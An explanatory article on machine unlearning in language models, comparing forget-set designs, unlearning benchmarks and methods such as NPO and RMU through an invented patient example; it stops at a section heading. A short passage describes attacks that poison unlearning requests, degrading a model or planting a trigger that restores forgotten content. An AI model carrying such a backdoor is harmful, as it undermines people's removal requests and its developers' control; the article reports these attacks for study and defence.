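# Machine unlearning in language models with and without the sensitive answers as training data

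## What unlearning is and what a forget set contains

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen information stops influencing it, or at least stops appearing in its output. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early work to privacy law, above all to the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is still unsettled whether that right covers a model already trained on the data. When large language models arrived, researchers extended the idea of unlearning to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build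 a weapon.

Nobody can delete a fact from a language model the way they would delete a record from a database, because the model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical parameters (its weights) that do not correspond to separate facts. Most unlearning methods therefore train the model further, which requires some description of what it should forget. Often that description is the sensitive text itself, so someone has to collect, store and process again the text that a person wanted removed. Other methods need less information.

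An invented case illustrates the difference. A hospital letter about a patient, Mara Ilic, has appeared on the web and in a model's training data. When a user asks "Which clinic treats Mara Ilic?", the model replies "the Harrow kidney clinic". She wants the model to stop disclosing this.

### How a model comes to hold an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

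P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If each word of "the Harrow kidney clinic" is one token, a model that has learned the letter might give the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. These multiply to about 0.46, so nearly half of its sampled replies would name the clinic. A model that never saw the letter might give 0.9, 0.0002, 0.01 and 0.5, which multiply to about one in a million.

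The gap comes from training, which adjusts the weights to make each actual next token in the training text more probable. The same objective applies to a rule of grammar and a patient's clinic. General patterns help the model predict ordinary prose but not "Harrow", which it can only learn to predict better by storing something specific. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences, duplicated passages, larger models and longer prompts among the conditions that raise measured memorisation. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their training data. They gave each model the text that preceded each item in the original document. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, completed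 2.7%.

Language models memorise some texts more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so completely that it could reproduce nearly the whole text when given only the opening words. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability, it has only a 0.5% chance of producing the passage word for word. A chance higher than that almost always means that the model memorised the passage.

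A model has memorised text if its weights store it, and the text is extracted when the model reproduces it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says a verbatim match must customarily be at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) long to count as proof of memorisation, because shorter matches may be coincidence. The name of Mara Ilic's clinic is four words long, too short to meet that minimum. Her case involves another kind of memorisation, in which the model stores a link between a person and an attribute, whatever words it uses to express it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) singles out this kind as directly relevant to privacy.

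For facts this short, a comparison with a model that never saw the source is more telling than the length of a match. Triantafillou and colleagues use a definition that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave in 2020 for classifiers and that others have since adapted to language models. The memorisation score of a training example *x* in a dataset *D* is

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained on D gets x right] − Pr[a model trained on D without x gets x right]

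With the invented figures for Mara Ilic, the hospital letter scores about 0.46. If a dozen other pages also named her clinic, the letter's score could fall to nearly zero even though the model still answered correctly.

The obvious remedy is to remove the letter from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, but it is rarely affordable for large models. Bogen and colleagues explain that a new run wastes everything the developer spent on the old one, and that thousands of people might file requests. Handling requests in batches would reduce the number of runs but not the cost of each. Retraining also requires finding every document from which the model could have learned a fact. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, doubt that this is realistic, because one piece of knowledge may come from many documents and outsiders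 usually have no access to the training data.

### Four kinds of forget set

The forget set is the data that specifies what an unlearning method should remove. The retain set is data on which the model's behaviour should not change, such as data about other patients, other clinics and general knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the usual training objective as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, to remove what the forget set covers while preserving the model's behaviour on the retain set.

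A forget query is a question whose answer the model should no longer give, such as "Which clinic treats Mara Ilic?". The forget answer is the undesirable response to that query, in this case "the Harrow kidney clinic". Forget sets for the same request can contain very different things.

| Forget set | What it holds for Mara Ilic | What someone who reads it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The hospital letter | Her clinic, and everything else in the letter |
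| Paired | The forget query with its forget answer | Her clinic, and by implication her illness |
| Query-only | The forget query alone | That some clinic treats her |
| Anchor | The name "Mara Ilic" | That someone wants something about her forgotten |

Forget sets lower in the table expose less, but they also specify less about what to forget. The letter contains addresses, dates and stock phrases that nobody needs the model to forget. The pair identifies one fact. The query alone does not specify which reply is harmful. An anchor, meaning a minimal description of the target such as a name, does not specify what the target includes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with a request to forget the novelist Stephen King, which might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

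A language model's forget set need not be part of its training data, although older definitions require it to be. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a request need not identify any training documents, since the fact to be forgotten may come from records that nobody can name. A paired forget set may consist of sentences that someone wrote for the purpose and that the model has never seen.

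### Matching a retrained model, or keeping an answer out of the output

Retraining supplies one standard of success. If *D* is the training data and *F* the part to remove, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a model trained on *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the comparison is between two distributions of models, and in practice researchers ask for approximate agreement:

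Dist(unlearned models, models retrained without F) ≤ τ

Here Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ a tolerance. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal.

The other goal is to stop the model from giving out the information, regardless of what a retrained model would do. Most work on generative models pursues this goal, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression, as opposed to removal. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. Suppose a patients' newsletter in the training data also mentioned where Mara Ilic goes for treatment. A model retrained without the hospital letter would still answer "the Harrow kidney clinic". A method that imitated the retrained model perfectly would meet the formal definition, but the model would still disclose where she is treated.

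A developer could instead train the model to reply "I don't know". The model would stop giving the answer, but its weights may still hold the link, and Xu and colleagues state that refusal alone does not establish removal. Yoon and colleagues collect studies in which paraphrased questions and small amounts of further training brought back supposedly forgotten answers. A blanket refusal also differs from what retraining would produce, because a model that had never read about Mara Ilic might well guess a clinic.

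Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning differently. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of the listed examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent, including instances that nobody listed. Their reference model for unlearning was trained on no examples of the concept, so it would have seen neither the letter nor the newsletter. This definition is closest to what Mara Ilic is asking for, but it is harder to check because someone would have to know which documents belong to the concept.

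What the forget set must contain depends on the goal. Matching a retrained model is defined only once the documents in *F* are specified, whereas work on keeping an answer out of the output can start from the question.

### What "reintroducing" sensitive content can mean

A common objection to training on forget answers is that it reintroduces the sensitive content. "Reintroduces" can mean three different things here, and each requires different evidence.

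One problem with including sensitive answers in a forget set is that handling the file exposes them. Somebody writes down "the Harrow kidney clinic" next to the query, a server stores the file, and an outside company may run the training. This exposure is secondary leakage, which Jin and colleagues give as a reason for supplying only a name. It happens outside the model, so even perfect unlearning doesn't prevent it.

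Training strengthens a model's memory of an answer when some step raises the answer's probability. Answer-based methods, which compute their training loss on forget answers, generally lower that probability. Another complaint about these methods is that training on the answer strengthens the model's memory of it. The worry is plausible because *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) counts repetition among the strongest influences on memorisation, but that finding is about ordinary training, which makes the repeated text more probable. Memory can also grow stronger without any answer in the forget set, for instance if the model produces "the Harrow kidney clinic" during training and the procedure rewards the reply.

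The remaining complaint is that training can suppress an answer so strongly that its absence becomes noticeable. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem using membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's loss on a text whether the text was in its training data. An unusually low loss suggests that it was. After unlearning, an abnormally high loss reveals the same thing. In the paper's example, the test links a patient to a disease by revealing that the patient's record was used to train a diagnostic model. *MUSE* compares how well the test separates forgotten texts from unseen ones in the unlearned model and in a retrained one, and counts a large difference in either direction as a leak.

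Mara Ilic's case could go wrong in the same way. An observer with access to the model's probabilities asks about twenty kidney clinics. Nineteen have similar, small probabilities, but Harrow's is a thousand times lower, so the observer can identify the clinic without the model naming it. An abnormal feature like this, which reveals what someone removed, is called a suppression trace.

### The test material

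Four benchmarks from 2024 supply much of the test material for unlearning in language models.

- **TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Experimenters first train a model on all the pairs, so that they know exactly where it learned the facts, then have it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and compare it with a model that saw only the rest. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the field's de facto testbed.
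- **RWKU** uses 200 famous people whom models already know. The unlearning method receives only a name, usually with a brief description. More than 13,000 probes then test what is left, about half of them attacks such as role play or a switch of language.
- **MUSE** takes documents as its forget sets: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with questions and answers derived from them for testing. Its six criteria cover verbatim recall, factual recall, privacy leakage, preserved usefulness, large removals and repeated requests.
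- **WMDP**, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, has about 4,000 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical hazards. The questions deal with knowledge adjacent to the dangerous details, so that publishing them does little harm. Unlearning should lower a model's accuracy on them, with 25% as the level of pure guessing, and leave its general knowledge intact.

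TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison. RWKU and WMDP do not, so Yoon and colleagues interpret them as tests of suppression. None of the four contains a real private person's secret. TOFU comes closest to Mara Ilic's situation, but its people are fictional.

TOFU, RWKU and MUSE score free-text replies with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the model's reply and the reference answer. TOFU and RWKU report recall, which is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference. MUSE uses the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reply. Experimenters usually read a low score on forget queries as success.

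ROUGE-L recall is crude for short secrets. If the reference is "the Harrow kidney clinic", the reply "She attends the kidney clinic in Harrow" contains three of the four words in order, "the kidney clinic", so its recall is 0.75. The reply "the Croydon kidney clinic" also scores 0.75, although it names the wrong place, and it still reveals the illness. "I don't know" scores zero, even where a retrained model would have guessed and scored higher. ROUGE-L also depends on the particular text the model produces, so Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the forget answer as well. A model can start to answer wrongly while that probability stays the same. Both measurements require the forget answer, so a developer who trains on the query alone must still keep "the Harrow kidney clinic" on file to use them.

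## How answer-based methods use the undesirable responses

In Mara Ilic's case, an answer-based method trains on the question "Which clinic treats Mara Ilic?" and the answer "the Harrow kidney clinic", and each update makes the model less likely to give that answer to that question. The methods differ in how strongly they lower the answer's probability and in what else they train on. In the formulas below, p is the model's current probability of giving the forget answer, and p₀ is that probability before unlearning, which is 0.46 in this example. Each formula shows the loss for one question-answer pair, and training averages it over the forget set.

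### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training minimises −log p, which makes an answer more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimises

L = log p

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) were among the first to make language models forget using gradient ascent, which researchers had already used on classifiers. They computed the loss only on the tokens of the undesirable response and found this much more effective than including the prompt's tokens as well.

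The weakness of gradient ascent is that it pushes hardest when the model has nothing left to forget. In ordinary training, the push on the raw score behind a token's probability is proportional to one minus that probability, so it shrinks as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this push but keeps its size, so the push grows as the probability falls. When the model gives "Harrow" a probability of 0.6, the push is 0.4. When the probability has fallen to 0.0002, the level of a model that never saw the hospital letter, the push is almost 1. These updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else.

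In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse. They measured it on TOFU with two scores from Maini and colleagues. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and a retrained one differ in the probabilities they assign to true and false answers. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. Model utility, which ranges from 0 to 1, summarises performance on everything the model should still know. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then declined drastically. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop.

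Yao and colleagues also found that the loss did not reliably show when a model had forgotten. They trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, to forget harmful replies. After about 200 batches the loss on those replies had risen above 60, but the model still produced harmful text. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it answered ordinary questions with nonsense too.

Gradient difference adds a retain term to limit this damage:

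L = log p − log p_R

where p_R is the probability of the correct answer to a question from the retain set. The forget answer enters only through the first term. Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain term did better than those without one, although none of their baselines unlearned effectively.

Yao and colleagues used a different retain term, which keeps the model's whole next-token distribution close to the original model's. This preserved ordinary performance better than training on correct replies. They also advise using retain data in the same format as the forget data. If one set consists of questions and the other of book text, the model can learn to respond to the format instead of forgetting the content. Another term in their loss trains the model to answer forget queries with unrelated replies taken from ordinary data, which requires the queries but not the forget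 answers.

### Preferring a refusal to the forget answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a way to fit models to human preferences. Each training example contains a prompt and two replies, one of which a person has marked as better. For unlearning, the developer uses a refusal such as "I don't know" as the better reply and the forget answer as the worse one. If r is the refusal's current probability and r₀ its original one, the loss is

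L = −(1/b) × log σ( b log(r/r₀) − b log(p/p₀) )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant the developer chooses. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more probable than it was at the start, and also when the forget answer becomes less probable.

Without the forget answers, the expression loses its second half, and the remaining half trains the model to refuse. Maini and colleagues also dropped the forget answers, but because they found the original DPO objective unstable. They trained the model on the retain set and on forget queries paired with one of 100 versions of "I don't know". They still called the method "preference optimization", although it doesn't compare the refusal with a worse reply. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, uses standard DPO with refusals as positive examples and forget samples as negative ones. Methods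 with nearly the same name can therefore differ in whether they need the sensitive text.

The better reply can be a plausible alternative fact instead of a refusal. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared code framework for unlearning methods and tests, includes a variant called AltPO, in which the model itself writes these alternatives. For Mara Ilic, the alternative might be "the Croydon kidney clinic".

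### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues removed the other half of the DPO loss. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), keeps the forget answer as the worse reply and has no better one:

L = (2/b) × log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵇ)

This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas log p can fall without limit. The practical difference shows in the gradient, which is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

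w = 2pᵇ / (pᵇ + p₀ᵇ)

With b = 0.1, the weight for Mara Ilic's clinic changes as follows.

| Probability of "the Harrow kidney clinic" | Fall from the original | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | None | 1 |
| 0.046 | Tenfold | 0.89 |
| 0.00046 | Thousandfold | 0.67 |
| About one in a million | About 500,000-fold | About 0.4 |

NPO starts out the same as gradient ascent, but its steps get smaller as the answer becomes less probable, so the model drifts from its original state more slowly. Zhang and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, where the distance from the starting point grew linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

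The constant b controls how quickly the weight shrinks. With b = 1, the weight would be 0.18 after a tenfold fall and 0.002 after a thousandfold fall. As b approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

The last row of the table gives the answer's probability in a model that never read the letter. NPO doesn't use that probability, because it compares the model only with its version from before unlearning. At one in a million, NPO still lowers the answer's probability with about 40% of the strength of gradient ascent, so it can push it below what retraining would produce and leave a suppression trace.

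In the TOFU experiments, which used Llama-2-7B-chat, only NPO-based methods achieved a forget quality above 0.05 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while largely preserving utility. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on the retain loss, the same method passed the threshold even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

In the 10% task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, but at higher weights forget quality fell again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes specific facts. The model then gives fluent answers with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would.

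The model processes the full sensitive answer even when its weight is small. To find the weight, the training program must compute p by running the model on "the Harrow kidney clinic" token by token. It also needs p₀, so the original model must process the answer at least once. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the forget set). With 20 authors to forget, the forget set holds 400 question-and-answer pairs, so the program processed answers 4,000 times. The file has to stay available until the last epoch ends.

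### SimNPO

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced two problems with NPO to its comparison with the original model. One is that the weight starts at 1 for every answer, and the paper found that most weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch. NPO therefore acts much like gradient ascent early on, and the model can lose a lot of utility before the weight has any effect.

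NPO also unlearns some answers less effectively than others. Its forget quality was 0.58 on the half of a TOFU forget set with the shorter answers and 0.81 on the half with the longer ones. It also did worse on answers that the model had memorised strongly. Both findings matter for private facts, since a clinic's name or a phone number is short, and people ask for its removal because the model has memorised it.

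Their alternative, SimNPO, drops p₀ and divides by the number of tokens in the answer, |a|:

L = (2/b) × log(1 + p^(b/|a|))

The full version includes a margin γ, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. The weight on the gradient is now at most 1/|a|, so it can reach 0.25 for Mara Ilic's four-token answer but only 0.025 for a forty-token one. SimNPO does not need the original model during training, but it still needs the answer. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests SimNPO on scientific claims and specifies that the average runs over answer tokens only.

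Fan and colleagues compared the methods on forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors, again with Llama-2-7B-chat. "Refusals only" in the table means training on "I don't know" replies.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.00000001 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Below 0.00000001 | 0.56 |
| Refusals only | Below 0.00000001 | 0.57 |
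| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

These scores reward resemblance to a retrained model, which would guess, and this partly explains why refusals do so badly.

It is less clear whether SimNPO preserves more of the model than NPO. Its utility on TOFU is only 0.01 higher. The gap was much larger on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, where SimNPO scored 48 on knowledge the model should keep and NPO scored 24, compared with 67 before unlearning. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that SimNPO often strayed far from the original model and badly reduced its utility, even with a retain loss. It attributes this to the lack of a comparison with the original model, the feature Fan and colleagues removed to improve NPO.

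### Scrambling representations instead of lowering probabilities

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, does not use the probability of an answer at all. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that forget passages produce meaningless activations at one chosen layer. Following the notation in Wang and colleagues' study of noisy forget sets, the loss is

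L = ‖M(x_F) − c·u‖² + α ‖M(x_R) − M₀(x_R)‖²

M(x) stands for the activations that text x produces in the model being trained, and M₀(x) for those in the original model. The random vector u stays fixed throughout training, c sets its length, and α weights the retain term. The first term moves the activations of a forget passage x_F towards the random vector, so later layers receive nothing useful. The second term keeps the activations of a retain passage x_R at their original values.

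RMU needs text, but the text doesn't have to be divided into questions and answers. For WMDP, the forget set contains fragments of articles about hazardous topics. Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered the Zephyr-7B model's accuracy on the biology and cyber questions while largely preserving its general knowledge. They note that the retain term protects only the kinds of text that the retain set covers.

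For Mara Ilic, the developer would feed in the whole hospital letter, which avoids having to write pairs but exposes more information than a pair would.

Wang and colleagues masked random tokens in the WMDP forget set and found that both RMU and NPO worked about as well with up to 30% of the tokens hidden. Rewriting the passages with a language model also made little difference. However, a collection of articles covers the same subject many times, whereas the hospital letter may name the clinic only once. If the mask covered "Harrow", nothing in the letter would identify the fact to forget.

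### What remains when the answers are deleted

Suppose a developer deletes every forget answer and keeps the queries.

| Method | What the forget answer contributes | What is left with the queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The text whose probability training lowers | No usable loss |
| Gradient difference | The same, in the forget term | Ordinary training on the retain set |
| DPO with a refusal | The worse reply | Training on refusals |
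| NPO | The worse reply, and both probabilities in the weight | No usable loss |
| SimNPO | The worse reply, and its length | No usable loss |
| RMU | Part of the passage to scramble | A loss on the text of the queries |

Gradient ascent could run on the query alone, but it would make the question improbable without identifying which reply is harmful. RMU's loss can be computed on any text, including the query alone. Given only "Which clinic treats Mara Ilic?", RMU would disrupt the model's processing of the question, including her name, without specifically targeting the clinic.

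The literature often divides these methods into targeted ones, which specify a replacement reply, and untargeted ones, which do not. An untargeted method can still depend on the forget answer, as do NPO and the adapter method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). For each token in a forget example, the adapter method calculates the change in activations that would make the original answer more likely, then trains a small added module to move the activations towards the opposite point. The calculation requires the original answer, but it does not strengthen the main model's memory of that answer because the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

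### Which methods remain standard

Researchers now use gradient ascent and gradient difference mostly as simple baselines. *Beyond Forgetting* still lists gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods, while *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes it as the simplest approach and one that leads to collapse. Researchers include it because it is easy to run and shows what happens without safeguards.

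NPO and RMU are the usual baselines in 2026. The September survey by Xu and colleagues uses NPO to represent methods that change output probabilities and RMU to represent those that change activations. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning of private information with 19 methods, including RMU and several variants each of gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) also uses NPO and RMU as baselines, and criticizes RMU for giving the model no guidance on what to say instead. SimNPO is also common, and *OpenUnlearning* includes it alongside gradient difference, NPO, RMU and DPO with refusals.

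No method is best on every measure. According to Xu and colleagues, *OpenUnlearning* compared methods on TOFU by combining scores for memorisation, privacy and utility. SimNPO ranked above RMU, which suppressed memorised answers more strongly but lost utility. Gradient difference also suppressed answers well, but it scored poorly on privacy because the resulting model behaved too differently from a retrained one. Without the privacy score, it ranked above SimNPO and RMU.

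### The case for training on undesirable responses

Yao and colleagues built their method around undesirable responses because these are cheaper to collect than the good responses needed for the main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model towards responses that people prefer, and people often have to write the examples. Undesirable responses are reported by users, and red teams, whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, can collect many more with automated tools. Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with little money should first stop the harmful responses and work on helpful ones later. They report better alignment than RLHF with 2% of its computing time.

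Their experiments support this for harmful replies. Before unlearning, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 54% of the prompts they used in training and 51.5% of similar prompts they had held back. Gradient ascent reduced these rates to 2% and 1%. The new replies were mostly blank space or nonsense, which Yao and colleagues accept as the best one can expect without examples of good replies.

The argument works here because the model has already produced the harmful replies, so the developer can collect them from its output. A sample of these replies can also stand for the whole category, as the results on the held-back prompts show. The same reasoning can apply to false answers, another test case from Yao and colleagues, as long as someone recognises that they are false. Their third case is copyrighted text, which is legally protected but easy to obtain. They bought the first Harry Potter novel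 as an e-book.

Yao and colleagues also list user privacy as an application, though it is not one of the three they tested. The argument about cost does not hold for private facts. The developer needs a separate answer for each person and each fact, because an answer naming one patient's clinic cannot represent answers about other patients. A red team that gets the model to name Mara Ilic's clinic has caused the disclosure she wants to prevent. The team also cannot tell whether the model guessed unless someone supplies the true answer. If Ilic reports the problem herself, she has to reveal or confirm the clinic.

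The forget set in *PrivUn* is an example of such data. Chen and colleagues took names and personal details from the public archive of emails by employees of the energy company Enron. They wrote each example as a request for a named person's detail, followed by the detail itself. This is easy to do with an archive that is already public, but a similar file for people whose details are still private would list those details alongside their names.

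Unlearning dangerous knowledge raises a similar difficulty, because a forget set that contained the details that WMDP omits would help attackers, even if a red team could easily produce it.

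## Where the undesirable responses come from and why they are hard to curate

The source of a forget answer must already have that answer. It can be the person who wants the answer removed, the original training data, a stronger model, or the target model, which is the model that should forget it.

| Source | Who or what must know the answer | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking | That person, then the developer | Nobody outside can see which facts the model has learned |
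| The training data | Whoever searches the data | The search misses some passages and picks up unrelated ones |
| A stronger model | The stronger model, and the company that runs it | It lacks private facts and may invent them |
| The target model | The target model, and whoever reads its output | It leaves some facts out and makes others up |

### Facts left out and facts the model never knew

Mara Ilic cannot see what the model has learned about her. She might ask it to forget her clinic and not think to mention her diagnosis, which it also learned. She might also add her home address to be safe, although the model never learned it. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both mistakes.

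The experiment used 20 of TOFU's invented authors, with 15 question-and-answer pairs about each. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on ten of each author's pairs, and the other five were held out. In the first run, the forget set contained only half of the pairs used in training. In the second, it also included the five held-out pairs for each author. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

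| Forget set | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Requested facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Requested and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the omitted facts lost about as much probability as facts about authors whom the model was supposed to remember. Their decline was general damage, and does not show that forgetting one fact about a person removes others. Kim and colleagues checked this with the gradients. A small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F raises the loss on another set D by approximately

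η × (g_F · g_D)

where η is the learning rate and g_F and g_D are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. The product is large when the gradients point in similar directions. For the omitted facts, it was barely larger than for the unrelated authors. A request that covered only Mara Ilic's clinic would probably leave her diagnosis in place.

Adding the never-learned facts hardly improved forgetting, but it reduced the probability of facts about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. Gradient ascent is prone to this because it makes its largest updates on improbable answers, and answers the model never learned are already improbable. NPO would not help much at first, since its weight starts at 1 for every answer. A retain term should reduce the damage, but this experiment did not use one.

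### Requests that are hard to check

Someone can also deliberately put text in a forget set that doesn't belong there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, argue that a company receiving removal requests has to verify who is asking and what each request covers, and that a file of user-supplied text makes both difficult. Someone could include other people's data, and the model would then forget information that nobody entitled to request its removal wanted removed.

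The file may also hide an attack. Li and colleagues cite studies in which attackers made the model worse at ordinary tasks by associating common, harmless words with unlearning, or planted a trigger that restored the forgotten content. They add that inspecting the file may not be enough to rule out such attacks. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit unlearning methods' tolerance for low-quality forget sets by deliberately submitting bad data.

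As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose accepting only an anchor, which is quick to read and leaves little room for planted text. The company would still need proof of the requester's identity, because a rival could submit a novelist's name to make the model forget the novelist. They test how well a model forgets from an anchor, but not how well this method resists abuse.

### Searching the training data

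A developer with access to the training data could search it for the passages the model learned the answer from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on copyrighted and other published works. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts and 50 books. The goal is for the model to stop reproducing a work's text while still answering questions about it.

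Text that a model should unlearn can be scattered across unrelated documents. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one training corpus, Jha and colleagues found matching text in at least 147 documents. About 20% of the lyrics of a song by the Weeknd matched passages in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Even a complete search might not be enough, because models can sometimes complete a text verbatim after developers have removed every exact match from the training data.

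For each of six models, Jha and colleagues chose up to 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing with exactly the next 100. They built forget sets with two keyword searches and one search for exact matches, then used SimNPO to unlearn each set. For comparison, they built another forget set directly from the passages used in the test.

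| Forget set | Fall in extractable passages from the requested works | Fall in extractable passages from other works |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search of later training data | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact-match search of later training data | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

On average, the searches suppressed other works slightly more than the requested ones. The test passages removed nearly everything they were meant to, but also most of what the models could reproduce from other works. The updates also harmed other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 percentage points on BBH, a test of reasoning, and accuracy on questions about the content of the songs and books fell by an average of 6.5 points across the six models.

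The unlearning method mattered as much as the search. Jha and colleagues reused the forget sets from the pretraining search on three of the models. SimNPO removed 10.5% of the extractable passages from the requested works, and RMU removed 32.8%. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own original predictions but with a lower score for each token of the forget text, removed 98.2%, along with 83.5% of the passages from other works. A weak result with one method therefore doesn't prove that the search found the wrong text. The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set meant more training steps, so the comparison between searches partly reflects how much text each one returned.

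Songs and books are relatively easy to search for, since anyone can look up the correct text. To search for Mara Ilic's clinic, a developer would have to already know its name or read every page that mentions her. An exact-match search for "the Harrow kidney clinic" would also miss a page that said she "sees a kidney specialist in Harrow".

### How exact the text must be

If unlearning worked with incomplete text, a developer might hide the sensitive words before training. Wang and colleagues found that NPO and RMU still work when about 30% of the tokens are randomly masked, which seems to support this idea. Before unlearning, their model answered 63.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 32.3% with the full text and 33.8% with the masked text. When more than 30% of the tokens were masked, unlearning became noticeably weaker.

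But random masking leaves most of the important words visible. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the terms related to biology, chemistry and disease, and 89.4% of them were still in the masked text. A term that appears several times stays visible if the mask misses it even once. If a collection of documents mentions "Harrow" ten times, a random 30% mask would hide all ten mentions with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, while a mask designed to protect Mara Ilic would always hide them all.

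Another of their experiments suggests that such a mask would fail. They trained on the selected terms alone and found that unlearning worked about as well as with the full text, so it depends mostly on the terms a developer would most want to hide. Wang and colleagues did not test a forget set with only those terms masked, but if the answer read "the [hidden] kidney clinic", NPO would target only the words that Mara Ilic does not mind the model knowing.

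Unlearning is less sensitive to wording. When RMU used forget passages rewritten by a language model, it reduced accuracy to 31.4%, and the resulting model got almost the same questions wrong as the one trained on the original text. Rewritten passages are useful if the original text is unavailable or badly written, but they don't protect anyone's privacy, because they still contain the fact.

### Asking a stronger model to write the forget set

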